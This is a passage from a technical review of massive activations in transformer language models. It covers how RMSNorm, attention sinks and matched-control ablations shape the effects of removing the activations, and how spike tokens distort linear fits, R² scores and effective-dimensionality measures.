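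The Jacobian fails because it describes the response only at the starting point. As the spikes shrink, the hidden state shrinks too, and the gain rises from 0.02 to 2.5. The next table shows the same example with both spikes multiplied by the same factor.

| Factor | Largest value | Change predicted by the Jacobian | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,114 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| 1.1 | 2,813 | 0.055 | 0.050 |
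| 0.9 | 2,301 | 0.055 | 0.061 |
| 0.5 | 1,279 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 256 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 26 | 0.55 | 44 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 90 |
| −1 | −2,557 | 1.1 | 128 |

For changes of 10 percent, the prediction is reasonably good. Even a 90 percent cut turns the normalised vector by less than five degrees, and most of the turn happens with larger cuts. The vector has made half of its turn, about 45 degrees, when the two spikes are scaled to about 0.009 of their original size. At that point they are together only as long as the other 4,094 coordinates combined, and the largest value is about 22. Reversing the sign of both spikes has the greatest effect, because the normalised vector then points almost exactly the opposite way.

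The ratio between the spikes also matters. Zeroing only the larger one changes the normalised vector by about 64, while the Jacobian predicts 28. This prediction is much closer because the change is no longer almost parallel to h.

A large change in the normalised vector does not always damage a model. Sun and colleagues (2024) show that LayerNorm in Phi-2 also reduces spike tokens to vectors with a few dominant coordinates, so zeroing the massive activations should change these vectors greatly. Yet Phi-2 still worked after zeroing in Owen and colleagues' tests, perhaps because its later layers restore the values. The calculation explains why removal can greatly change the next block's input, but whether the model then fails depends on its later layers.

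### Mean replacement as a small change

Massive activations vary a little from text to text, which provides a test of small changes. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest values have standard deviations of 141 and 83, each about 5.5 percent of its mean. In LLaMA2-13B, the two values average −1,277.5 and −787.8, with standard deviations of 14.6 and 8.0, or about 1 percent each.

The matching percentages suggest that the two spikes in each model grow and shrink together, although Sun and colleagues (2024) do not report their correlation. If the spikes do move together, the variation lies almost entirely along h. In that case, when a value is one standard deviation from its mean, replacing it with the mean changes the normalised vector of LLaMA2-7B by only about 0.03, compared with 90 for zeroing. If the largest value changed by one standard deviation (141) while the other stayed fixed, the normalised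 vector would change by about 1.5. The figure of 141 is uncertain, because Sun and colleagues call it a standard deviation in the text but a variance in the table's caption. If the caption is right, the standard deviation is only about 12, and both the 0.03 and the 1.5 would be smaller.

Mean replacement does almost no harm to LLaMA2, as expected from these numbers. A change of 141 is about 700 times the median activation, but it is small compared with a hidden state of length 2,968. The result therefore shows that the model tolerates changes of a few percent, but it is not direct evidence about changes of 50 or 90 percent.

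RMSNorm also helps explain why massive activations would work as constants. It removes nearly all of the variation in spike size before the vector enters the next block, so later layers could hardly use that variation even if it carried information. Replacing massive activations with their mean is harmless in nearly every model, so small and large changes differ in effect only in the models that zeroing damages.

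The token is much more sensitive just before the spikes appear. In the earlier example of the quadratic amplifier, the output λd cos²θ was 2,621 for an eigenvalue of 1 and a cosine of 0.8. Its slope with respect to the angle is −λd sin 2θ, so turning the input by one degree changes the spike by about 69, and a turn of about two degrees produces the natural variation of 141. The step-up block can therefore amplify a small difference between two texts into a difference of 100 or more in the residual stream. However, it changes both spikes by nearly the same percentage, so almost none of this difference remains in the output of the next RMSNorm.

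### Experiments with graded changes

A direct test would be to multiply the massive activations by factors such as those in the table and measure perplexity for each factor. Several experiments come close to this, but each also changes something else.

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues scaled the weight that produces the largest activation. They found that in many models a single entry of the matrix D, in an early feed-forward block, largely produces a massive activation. In LLaMA2-7B this weight connects intermediate coordinate 7890 to coordinate 2533 of the residual stream. Mao and colleagues later identified column 7890 by a different method.

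Yu and colleagues multiplied such weights by factors from 0 to 3. At each model size, some factor slightly improved average accuracy, and they report that strengthening the weight can help up to a point. Setting the weight to zero in the original Llama-7B raised perplexity on WikiText from 5.67 to 1,211 and lowered average accuracy from 70.1 to 35.1 percent. The intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 percent as the next word after "Summer is hot. Winter is". With the weight set to zero, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0 percent. Removing the model's 7,000 largest other weights raised perplexity only to 6.08.

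Strengthening this weight therefore has little effect, but removing it causes collapse. The collapse seems at first to contradict the RMSNorm calculation, because removing the weight reduced the massive activation by only 75 percent. If all the spikes had shrunk to a quarter of their size together, the normalised vector in the LLaMA2-7B example would have changed by only about 1.7.

Part of the explanation may be that the weight writes to one coordinate, so removing it changes the ratio between the spikes. In the LLaMA2-7B example, reducing only one of the two spikes to a quarter of its size changes the normalised vector by 25 or 40, depending on which one shrinks. The weight also affects the same coordinate at every other token. Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the massive activation where it first appears. Average accuracy recovered only to about 50 percent, regaining roughly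 42 percent of what was lost, and perplexity was still 721. More than half of the lost accuracy must therefore have come from something other than the smaller massive activation, so the curve for the weight can't be used as the curve for the activation.

Mao and colleagues also found an abrupt step in attention when they swept the gating channel, which changed the input to the step-up block. Their sweep shows when that block stops making a sink, but not how large the resulting spikes need to be.

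Separately trained models offer some evidence about larger spikes. In the seven-billion-parameter runs by Sun and colleagues (2026), training without weight decay roughly tripled the largest activation, but the share of heads with an attention sink fell from 46.0 to 33.8 percent. Training on twice as many tokens halved the largest activation but raised that share to 63.3 percent. Sun and colleagues conclude that once spikes dominate the normalised vector, further growth adds little to the sinks. This agrees with the calculation, in which doubling the spikes changes the vector by only 0.28. But each network's weights adapted to its own spikes during training, and the changes in training may have affected the sinks in other ways.

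McClendon and colleagues enlarged activations in a trained model and then continued training it. In one version they scaled up only the largest activation at the sink token, and in another they scaled up the 16 largest coordinates together, raising the token's root mean square by the same amount. The first change distorted the vector's direction 11 times as much as the second, but training removed similar fractions of the excess, 73 and 71 percent. When they enlarged a small random coordinate, training removed only about 20 percent. Training seems to have corrected the vector's length rather than its direction. The experiment measures how the network recovers, not how the enlarged values affect its predictions.

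### A second threshold in softmax

Attention adds a threshold of its own. Take the head from the earlier example, in which the sink has a score of 1 and 999 other tokens have scores of −8. If the sink's score is s, its share of the attention is

a = eˢ / (eˢ + 999e⁻⁸)

The sink's share of attention, a, is 89 percent when s is 1. The slope of the share is a(1 − a), or about 0.1 here, so lowering the score by 0.1 reduces the share by only one percentage point. The share drops to half when s is ln 999 − 8, about −1.1, and to 5 percent when s is −4. Small changes in a strong sink's score therefore have little effect, but a drop of a few units removes nearly all of its attention.

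The two thresholds can be combined. Suppose that the first token would have a score of −8, like the others, if its spikes were gone. The key depends linearly on the normalised vector. If φ is the angle between that vector and the direction of the spikes, the score for a fixed query is

s = cos φ − 8 sin φ

In this made-up head, multiplying both spikes by 0.1 leaves the sink with about 80 percent of the attention. The share falls to 50 percent at a factor of about 0.03 and to 3 percent at 0.01. At about 0.03, the largest spike is still about 80 and the normalised vector has turned by only 15 degrees, so the sink fails well before the spikes stop dominating the vector.

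The threshold will vary between real heads because their scores differ, and it also depends on the number of tokens. With only 99 other tokens at −8, the sink's score would have to fall to about −3.4 to halve its share of attention. The average loss of attention over many heads and text lengths may therefore be more gradual than the loss in any one head.

Reversing the sign of the spikes would be particularly informative. In this example, the sink's score would go from 1 to about −1, leaving it with roughly half of the attention. Its value vector would also reverse, so the head would add its nearly constant output with the wrong sign. If the model failed while much of the sink remained, the sign of that output would have to matter, not just the attention the sink absorbs.

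### What the skip connection carries forward

The low gain of RMSNorm does not erase a small change from the residual stream, because the direct path around each block, known as a skip connection, bypasses the normalisation. If J_F is the Jacobian of a block F with respect to the normalised vector, and the other tokens stay fixed, a small change δ leaves the block as

δ + J_F J δ

The first term is the original change, which the skip connection carries forward unaltered, and the second is the block's response. If the block enlarges a change in its normalised input by at most a factor of G, the response in LLaMA2-7B has a norm of at most 0.02G‖δ‖ at the spike token and 2.5G‖δ‖ at an ordinary token. For G = 10, these limits are about 0.2 and 25 times the size of the original change. The block's total gain, including the skip connection, is therefore close to 1 at the spike token unless G is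 large.

A small change made after the step-up block can stay almost intact in the residual stream until the step-down block cancels the spikes. Its effect may then grow, because the hidden state's norm falls sharply and RMSNorm divides by a much smaller number. This could happen even to a change in the size of the spikes. Enlarging both spikes by 10 percent after layer 2 would hardly change the normalised input to the step-down block in layer 31, so that block would probably write nearly the same cancelling values as before. About 256 and −151 would be left over, far larger in magnitude than the 0.4 at other coordinates.

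Such a remainder would probably do little harm to most predictions. In LLaMA2-7B, only one attention block comes after the cancellation, so later tokens can attend to the first token only once more. The first token's final state is used only to predict the second token of the text.

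## Do comparable changes elsewhere really do less?

Zeroing massive activations does far more damage than zeroing the same number of ordinary values, but zeroing ordinary values is usually a change thousands of times smaller. No published experiment seems to compare removing massive activations with making an equally large change elsewhere. Small changes to ordinary hidden states also have little effect, while larger ones have a sharp effect. However, most experiments that test this alter only the last token of a text, so they reveal little about spike tokens.

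### Three meanings of "comparable"

Two changes to a hidden state can be comparable because they alter the same number of coordinates, have the same Euclidean length, or move each coordinate by the same multiple of its normal variation.

In LLaMA2-7B, zeroing the largest activation and zeroing a median one each change one activation, but the largest changes by about 2,557 and the median one by only 0.2. The changes also differ in size relative to each activation's normal variation. The largest activation moves by about 18 of its standard deviations, while the median one, which has a standard deviation of 0.3, moves by less than one.

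No single control can match all three. The ordinary coordinate would have to change by 5.4 to move 18 standard deviations, but by 2,557, or about 8,500 standard deviations, to match the length.

The right match depends on the question. Matching the number of values changed helps an engineer decide which values a compressed model can do without. Matching the length of the change tests whether the network is unusually sensitive per unit of change, the property that matters for a local linear model. Matching the normal variation shows whether the model reacts unusually strongly to changes of a size that different texts could plausibly produce.

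The length of a change can also be measured relative to the length of the vector being changed. RMSNorm keeps only a vector's direction, so rotating any hidden state of LLaMA2-7B by 10 degrees changes the normalised vector by about 11, before the learned scale is applied. This rotation takes a change of length 4.5 at an ordinary token with a hidden state of length 25.6, but 517 at a spike token with a hidden state of length 2,968.

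Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the first token's vector in Llama 3 8B is normally at least 100 times as long as other tokens' vectors. When they removed what the early feed-forward block adds to this token, its length stayed within a factor of two of the others, and the attention sinks disappeared. The intervention therefore removed at least about 98 percent of the vector's length.

### Which controls have researchers used?

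Most of the well-known controls match the outlier changes only in the number of coordinates altered. Kovaleva and colleagues, Puccetti and colleagues, and Li disabled random dimensions, while Sun and colleagues zeroed median-sized values. These controls show that a few such coordinates are dispensable, which is unsurprising given how small their values are.

Owen and colleagues applied mean replacement to many more models, but it alters the same coordinates as zeroing does, so it can't show what an equally large change elsewhere would do.

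Two controls take size into account. Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the largest LayerNorm biases in BERT-base, and Yu and colleagues removed thousands of large weights. But both controls go by the size of the weights, and removing a large weight doesn't necessarily cause a large change in the hidden state.

Mao and colleagues compared equally large values at different coordinates when they tested the gating channel, but only in the input to the step-up block. Making the same comparison with the massive activations themselves would test whether later layers depend on those activations being at particular coordinates, but nobody seems to have published this test.

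McClendon and colleagues ran the closest experiment to a matched control for massive activations, in a model with 51 million parameters. They zeroed or doubled the weights that write the largest activation, resumed training for 200 to 300 steps and measured how far the activation returned to normal. The massive activation recovered more strongly than a random coordinate whose weights had the same norm, but the random coordinate also had a smaller activation. The difference disappeared when they compared enlargements matched by root mean square, which weakens the initial evidence that training specifically regulates massive activations.

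The learned normalisation scales showed a similar pattern. They were low at all eight of the largest coordinates, not only at the one with the massive activation. The largest coordinate had a scale of 0.69, and all eight had scales between 0.65 and 0.84, compared with a median of about 1.25.

Such comparisons require other coordinates of similar size, which a fully trained model may not have. McClendon and colleagues sorted the coordinates by size and measured the largest ratio between neighbours. This ratio stayed low in their own models but reached about 17 in Pythia-410m by the end of training. In a model with such a gap, researchers can't zero another naturally occurring value of similar size as a control and would have to add an artificial one.

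As in BERT, testing coordinates one at a time can understate their combined effect. In an early checkpoint of Pythia-410m, removing one of the three main coordinates lowered attention to the sink by 0.004 to 0.015. Removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of their separate effects. Removing random coordinates had a negligible effect.

### Activation plateaus and stable regions

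An activation plateau is a region around a hidden state in which changes barely affect the model's output. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, studied plateaus early in GPT-2 small. They pushed the hidden state of the last token in a ten-token prompt towards a target in 100 steps of length 0.5. This hidden state typically has a length of about 56. The final hidden state changed little at first and then abruptly.

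The steepest change came after 41 steps on average (a length of about 21) when the target was the hidden state of another prompt, and after 52 steps (about 26) when it was a random point from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real hidden states. These random targets are a fairly strict control, because they match both the length of the change and the pattern of normal variation. The model was more sensitive to the real directions, but only by a factor of about 1.3.

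Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, mapped larger areas in the Qwen2 and OLMo models. They replaced the last token's hidden state after the first layer with mixtures of two states, A and B, taken from different prompts:

A + α(B − A), with α between 0 and 1

With unrelated prompts, the output typically stayed close to the one for A, jumped near the middle, and then stayed close to the one for B. Janiak and colleagues call the areas where the output barely changes stable regions. When the prompts had similar meanings, such as two sentences about a cloud of "mist" or "dust", the output of the smallest Qwen2 model changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the states for such prompts lie in the same region.

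The jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened with training. Models with random weights had almost none, even though they had the same normalisation steps, so the plateaus must be largely learned. The jumps were smoother when the researchers changed the state after the seventh layer. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

A flat response followed by a sharp one is therefore not unique to massive activations. But in the RMSNorm calculation for LLaMA2-7B, this pattern came from the arithmetic of a single normalisation step, whereas plateaus depend on many trained layers.

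Both studies changed only the last token, so they provide limited evidence about spike tokens. Every later token can attend to the first token, so a change there can affect many predictions, while a change at the last token affects only one. Zeroing a spike might therefore do more damage than a change of equal length at the last token simply because it affects more predictions.

### Equal lengths in different directions

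The effect of a change depends on its direction as well as its length. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared two changes of equal length in Pythia-410M. One rescaled a hidden state and the other rotated it in a random direction. They applied the changes at every token in eight middle layers, where hidden states typically have lengths of 15 to 25.

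When both changes had a length of 1, rotation raised the loss by 0.37, about 43 times as much as rescaling, which raised it by 0.009. At a length of 20, the increases were 7.8 and 5.4. On a test of subject–verb agreement, however, rescaling did more harm. At a length of 5, it lowered accuracy from 89.5 to 69.1 percent, while rotation lowered it only to 87.9 percent. Even when two changes have the same length, which one does more harm can depend on the test.

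Whether rescaling or rotation does more damage can also depend on the model. In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, small rescalings raised the loss about five times as much as small rotations. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalisation is responsible. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because LayerNorm and RMSNorm both undo a rescaling before the vector enters the next block.

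These experiments included the first token but did not report its effect separately. They also changed every token's vector by the same absolute length. If the first token's vector was hundreds of units long, a change of length 5 would have rotated it by less than three degrees. The results therefore mostly describe ordinary tokens.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) uses rotations to test whether networks respond differently to meaningful directions. Researchers often assume that a network stores more features, such as gender or sentiment, than it has dimensions. The features then can't all be perpendicular, so they interfere slightly with one another. In theory, a network that computes with such features should suppress small mixtures of interference while still responding to individual features. The paper's term for this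 is feature-specific error correction.

They rotated a hidden state h by an angle α without changing its length:

h(α) = cos α · h + sin α · ‖h‖ · u

Here u is a unit vector perpendicular to h. For each direction, they found the smallest angle at which the change near the output passed a threshold. Some directions came from pairs of sentences that differed in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The controls included random directions and differences between unrelated hidden states.

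The main measurement compares two directions with their mixtures. If α₁ and α₂ are the threshold angles for the two directions and α is the threshold angle for a mixture, they fit the exponent p in

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

where φ sets the proportions of the mixture. If both directions are equally sensitive and p is 2, every mixture has the same threshold angle as the directions themselves. If p is greater than 2, the model is less sensitive to mixtures.

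In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for the concept directions and close to 2 for the controls. The concept directions also had exponents above 2 in five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. But the difference is small in practice. To have the same effect as either direction alone, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs sin α to be larger by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p), which is only about 5 percent when p is 2.3. The exponent for the network's true features could be higher. In a toy model with known features, it was between 3 and 3.4, but fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the tested directions were moderately misaligned with those features.

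The exponent describes how mixtures compare with single directions, not how sensitive the single directions are. By one measure of the change in predictions, sensitivity varied by a factor of up to about 70 between directions. Researchers would therefore need to test a wide range of controls of equal length, not only a random direction.

The main experiments again changed activations at the last token, this time in five-token prompts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report the same pattern at other positions but don't specify those positions in the text. Their results support the idea that changes along different ordinary directions have unequal effects, but they don't support any specific claim about massive activations.

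### Changing separate subspaces

In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) tested much larger parts of the hidden state in ten instruction-tuned models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda first separated out the output layer's direction for the predicted next token. Two small subspaces, D and S, captured the directions in which the rest of the state varied most between prompts. The complement contained everything else, more than 99 percent of the dimensions.

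The table below shows the effect of changing each part once, about an eighth of the way through the network. Scrambling shuffles a vector's coordinates and flips their signs at random, which preserves its length. KL divergence, in nats, measures how much the predicted next-token probabilities changed.

| Part | Dimensions | Change | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement | Thousands | Scrambled | 2.846 |
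| D | About 4 | Rotated at random | 0.052 |
| Complement | Thousands | Halved | 0.047 |
| S | About 10 | Rotated at random | 0.038 |
| D | About 4 | Halved | 0.010 |
| S | About 10 | Halved | 0.005 |

Guda reports that scrambling the complement, which has thousands of dimensions, had an effect 50 to 1,000 times as large as changing D or S. Divided evenly over 4,000 dimensions, that effect is about 0.0007 nats per dimension, compared with 0.013 per dimension for D. Effects on different dimensions don't simply add up, but this rough calculation suggests that an average dimension in D matters more than one in the complement.

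The changes also differed in length. Scrambling the complement moves it by about 1.4 times its length, because the scrambled vector is almost perpendicular to the original. Halving the complement moves it by half its length. The change from scrambling is thus nearly three times as long as the change from halving, but its effect was 60 times as large, so length alone can't explain the difference.

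Later layers reversed much of the change to D. The rotation turned this part of the hidden state by about 102 degrees, but in the seven models without mixture-of-experts layers, it returned to within two degrees of its normal direction by the second-to-last layer. By contrast, no later block in LLaMA2-7B restores the massive activations after they are set to zero.

It is unclear whether the single-pass test changed the first token. Guda built the subspaces from the last token of each prompt. D and S capture differences between prompts, so a large value that hardly varies would mostly fall into the complement. If the test changed the first token, scrambling the complement would have moved that token's massive activations to other coordinates, and this alone could have caused much of the effect.

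A related test suggests that the scrambling may have left spike tokens intact. When Guda scrambled the complement once at the start of text generation, only 6.1 percent of outputs stayed identical, but 2.5 percent became incoherent or otherwise failed. The models included Llama and Mistral-7B, whose relatives or earlier versions collapsed when researchers zeroed their massive activations. Such mild damage would be surprising if the models had lost their attention sinks.

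### How much of the contrast survives?

The earlier LLaMA2-7B example illustrates how much the choice of control matters. Zeroing only the larger spike changes the normalised vector by about 64. The table shows the effect of changing one ordinary coordinate instead, at an ordinary token and at the spike token.

| Size of the ordinary change | What it matches besides number | Effect at an ordinary token | Effect at the spike token |
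|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Nothing | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| 5.4 | Standard deviations | 13 | 0.1 |
| 2,557 | Length | 89 | 45 |

When the two changes are matched only in the number of values altered, zeroing the spike has more than 100 times the effect of the change at an ordinary token. This agrees with the published controls, and the comparison is valid for deciding which values can be removed from a model.

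Matching the standard deviations reduces the difference to a factor of about five at an ordinary token, but the factor is still in the hundreds at the spike token. The factor of five is uncertain because it assumes that the ordinary coordinate varies by 0.3 at both tokens and that 141 is the spike's standard deviation.

When the changes have equal length, the contrast in the next block's input nearly disappears. The effect is larger than 64 at an ordinary token and somewhat smaller at the spike token. For small changes of equal length, the contrast reverses because RMSNorm has a much lower gain at the spike token.

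These figures cover one normalisation step, not the damage to the model's predictions. Adding 2,557 to an ordinary coordinate of the first token would leave both original spikes in place, and after RMSNorm they would be about 76 percent as large as they would be without the change. The attention sink might survive, depending on how the key weights for the new coordinate affect the attention scores. Zeroing could then still do more harm than an equally large change at the same token, because it removes the specific values that later layers learned to use.

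## How do these values distort linear models fitted to many tokens?

A single spike token can account for nearly all of the squared length in a set of hidden states. A linear model fitted to that set can therefore score very well even if it predicts nothing useful about the other tokens. The imbalance also makes the hidden states appear to vary in only one or two directions. Researchers can leave out spike tokens, rescale the coordinates or fit spike tokens separately, but each method has drawbacks.

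### Fitting and scoring one matrix

A population-level linear map is a single matrix that approximates what a layer does to many tokens. Researchers run texts through the model and stack the hidden states before the layer as the rows of a matrix H and those after it as the rows of H′. They then choose the matrix T and the constant vector b that minimise the squared error

E = ‖H′ − HT − 1bᵀ‖²

where 1 is a column of ones and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. A Jacobian describes small changes around one hidden state, whereas T describes differences between whole hidden states.

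To compare layers, researchers usually divide the error by the total variation of the output. This gives the variance explained,

R² = 1 − E / ‖H′ − mean‖²

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. Another score is the cosine similarity between each token's predicted and actual vectors, averaged over tokens.

R² weights each token by roughly its squared length. In the LLaMA2-7B example, a spike token has a length of about 2,968 and an ordinary token has a length of 25.6, so the spike token counts as much as 13,400 ordinary tokens. It accounts for 77 percent of the total squared length in a 4,096-token text and 99 percent in a 128-token text. Subtracting the mean barely reduces this imbalance, because in a text of n tokens it removes only about 1/n of the spike token's squared length.

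The next table gives scores for two crude maps, one that projects each vector onto the spike token's direction and one that returns each vector unchanged. The example assumes that the layer does not change the spike token and rotates each ordinary token so that its new direction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with its old one.

| Map | R², 128 tokens | R², 4,096 tokens | R², ordinary tokens only | Average cosine, 128 tokens |
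|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the spike direction | 0.991 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Predicts no change | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

On short texts, a map that erases every ordinary token has an R² within 0.01 of a fairly good map's. The average cosine reveals the failure because it weights every token equally. The second row also shows that the skip connection alone can produce a high score, so "no change" is a better baseline than zero.

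In the layers where the spike stays constant, it inflates the fit's score more than it distorts the fitted matrix. Along the spike direction, the ordinary tokens of a 128-token text have a combined squared length of about 20, compared with 8.8 million for the spike token. The fit therefore suits only the spike token in that direction, but with enough texts it can still fit ordinary tokens in the other 4,095 directions. A fit limited to a few directions does worse because the spike direction is the first one it keeps.

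At the step-up layer, the matrix T is itself inaccurate. If the first token enters with a length of 25.6 and leaves with a length of 2,968, T needs a gain of about 116 along that token's input direction. An ordinary token pointing in an unrelated direction still has a component of about 0.4 along it. With 128-token texts, least squares gives a gain of about 112, which reproduces 97 percent of the spike but adds an error of about 45 to a typical ordinary token. That error is larger than the token's entire length, yet R² could still reach 0.97. The real feed-forward block avoids this error because its response is roughly quadratic. In the earlier amplifier example, the largest output for such a token was about 1.

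### Rogue dimensions

Cosine similarity protects against one very long token, but not against a coordinate that is large at every token. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, called such coordinates rogue dimensions. They split the cosine similarity of two vectors into one term per coordinate,

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In the final layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 coordinates supplied 97 percent of the average similarity. In the eleventh layer of XLNet, one coordinate supplied 99.6 percent.

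Rogue dimensions determine which tokens look similar, as well as how similar tokens look on average. A large constant coordinate would raise every similarity equally and leave the ranking of pairs mostly intact. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for this by removing the coordinates that contributed most to similarity and comparing the new similarities with the old ones. After they removed one coordinate from the eleventh layer of BERT, the new similarities explained only 4.6 percent of the variance in the old ones. The figure was 99.8 percent for Word2Vec, an older model with one fixed vector per word.

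The same problem affects how linear maps are scored. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the others have a standard deviation of 0.77. A map that always outputs 180 for that coordinate and zero for the rest would have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the actual hidden state at a typical token.

Rogue dimensions and massive activations are strongest at some of the same tokens. In all four transformers that Timkey and van Schijndel tested, the rogue dimensions responded strongly to the first position, the period, or both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between pairs of first tokens was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens in other positions.

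Coordinates that dominate a similarity score don't necessarily have much effect on the model's predictions. When Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed the dominant coordinates in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the predictions hardly changed. This is consistent with the results of Kovaleva and colleagues, who severely damaged BERT by disabling such coordinates in every layer but found little effect when they disabled them only in the last layer.

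### Effective dimensionality

Researchers often describe a set of hidden states by counting the principal components needed to explain a fixed share of their variance. These components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the states vary along them. Li and Subramani (2025) made this count at every layer in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, as part of a survey of 25 models. In GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, one or two components explained 50 to 90 percent of the variance at middle depths. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2, the count fell gradually and stayed in the hundreds.

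The collapse coincided with very large activations. The maximum activation was about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. The Llama figure is surprising because Sun and colleagues found massive activations in that model. The paper sometimes calls the model Llama 3.1 8B, but Shi and colleagues found massive activations in that version too.

The likely reason is the choice of tokens. Li and Subramani fed whole sentences to the models but recorded activations only at nouns, verbs and adjectives, using the last token of any word that the tokenizer had split. This excludes punctuation and any BOS token. The tokenizers of Llama and Gemma normally add a BOS token, and the massive activations occur there, outside the sample. The tokenizers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 normally don't add one, so the first word of a sentence can be a spike token and enter the sample. OLMo-2 also fits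 this explanation, because Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in its 7B version.

Li and Subramani do not say whether they used BOS tokens, so this explanation is an inference. But a few spike tokens would be enough to produce the collapse. Using the lengths from the LLaMA2-7B example, one spike token among 1,000 sampled words would account for 93 percent of the total squared length. The difference between the two groups of models may therefore come largely from tokenizer settings rather than from how the models represent words.

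The states of ordinary words can still hold detailed information despite the collapse. Halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, a linear classifier identified a word's grammatical form, such as plural or past tense, with 95.9 percent accuracy, compared with 97.4 percent for Llama-3-8B. Classifiers identified the word itself less accurately, at 61.0 percent in Qwen and 79.6 percent in Llama, so some real difference between the models may remain.

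### Compression valleys

In many language models, the hidden states of a text seem to occupy far fewer directions in the middle layers than in the early or late layers. This dip is called a compression valley. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a single token can cause it if its hidden state has a large enough norm.

Their measure is the entropy of the singular values of the matrix X, which has one row per token. The squared singular values σⱼ² divide the total squared length among perpendicular directions, so

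H(X) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ, with pⱼ = σⱼ² / Σₖ σₖ²

The entropy is low when one direction holds most of the total. Let M be the squared length of the first token and R the combined squared length of the others. Let α be the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. That direction alone holds M + αR, and the largest squared singular value is the most that any direction can hold, so

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

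With c = M/R, the largest share p₁ is therefore at least p = (c + α)/(c + 1). The entropy is highest when the remaining r − 1 directions share the rest equally, which gives the upper limit

H(X) ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1)

In the LLaMA2-7B example, α is close to zero. The entropy of a 128-token text can then be at most about 0.14 bits, out of a possible 7. For a 4,096-token text the limit is about 3.6 bits out of 12, so the apparent compression depends heavily on the length of the text.

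In Pythia-410m, the limit almost matched the measured entropy in the middle layers. Across several models, layer-to-layer changes in the BOS token's length had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in the entropy. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the massive activations from Llama 3 8B, the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. They give these values in bits but label the plots "normalized entropy", so the unit is unclear, but the difference is large either way.

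They interpret the valley as a phase in which the model compresses information, but the theorem doesn't require compression. The length of one row is enough to lower the entropy, even if the ordinary tokens spread evenly over every available direction. Running the intact model and leaving that row out of the entropy calculation would show whether the other tokens compress as well. Removing the massive activation inside the model wouldn't test the same thing, because it also removes the attention sink and changes how the remaining tokens mix.

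The same doubt applies to the recovery in late layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the ratio of the BOS token's length to that of other tokens falls from more than 1,000 to less than 10, mostly because the other tokens grow. This would raise the entropy even if no token changed direction. In Gemma 7B, the BOS token is long from the start and the valley appears when the other tokens shrink, which shows that only the ratio matters.

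They also mention earlier work by Anton Razzhigaev and colleagues, who found almost linear transitions between layers at the same depths. A spike token that passes through unchanged would make one direction more dominant and raise the linearity score, so such scores need checking on ordinary tokens alone.

### Recent fitted maps

Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, fitted one matrix T per layer to GPT-2, RoBERTa, Llama-3.2-1B and a small DeepSeek model. They pooled all tokens from 2,000 Wikipedia sequences, subtracted the mean and solved for T by least squares, using a pseudoinverse. Their method does not remove or separate the first token. They measured the error as its length divided by the length of the output. By this measure, the map that erased every ordinary token in the 128-token example would have an error of only about 10 percent.

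The problem may be smaller in Fu and colleagues' data than in the raw residual stream, because they say they took the states "after layer normalization but before residual connections". If these are the normalised vectors that a block reads, then before the learned scale is applied, a spike token's vector is about as long as any other token's and would hold only about 1/128 of the total squared length in a 128-token text.

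Fu and colleagues' main finding is that the maps of the three decoder models lose effective rank in the middle layers and regain it later, while the effective rank of RoBERTa's maps stays high. They define effective rank as the number of singular values above some fraction of the largest one, so a single huge gain can lower the count by raising the threshold. In the step-up example, with a gain of 112 in one direction and a cutoff of 1 percent, every direction with a gain below 1.12 would not be counted. Only a repeat of the analysis without the spike tokens could show how much of this loss and recovery remains.

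Dynamic mode decomposition fits a single matrix A to several successive steps, so that hᵢ₊₁ ≈ A hᵢ at each one. The eigenvalues of A then describe which patterns grow, fade or rotate with depth. This suits a process that follows the same rule at every step, but massive activations don't. In LLaMA2-7B they stay constant for 28 layers and then vanish in one. If A acts on the spike direction alone, the best single eigenvalue is 28/29, or about 0.97, which would shrink the spike to 37 percent of its size over the 28 layers where it actually stays constant.

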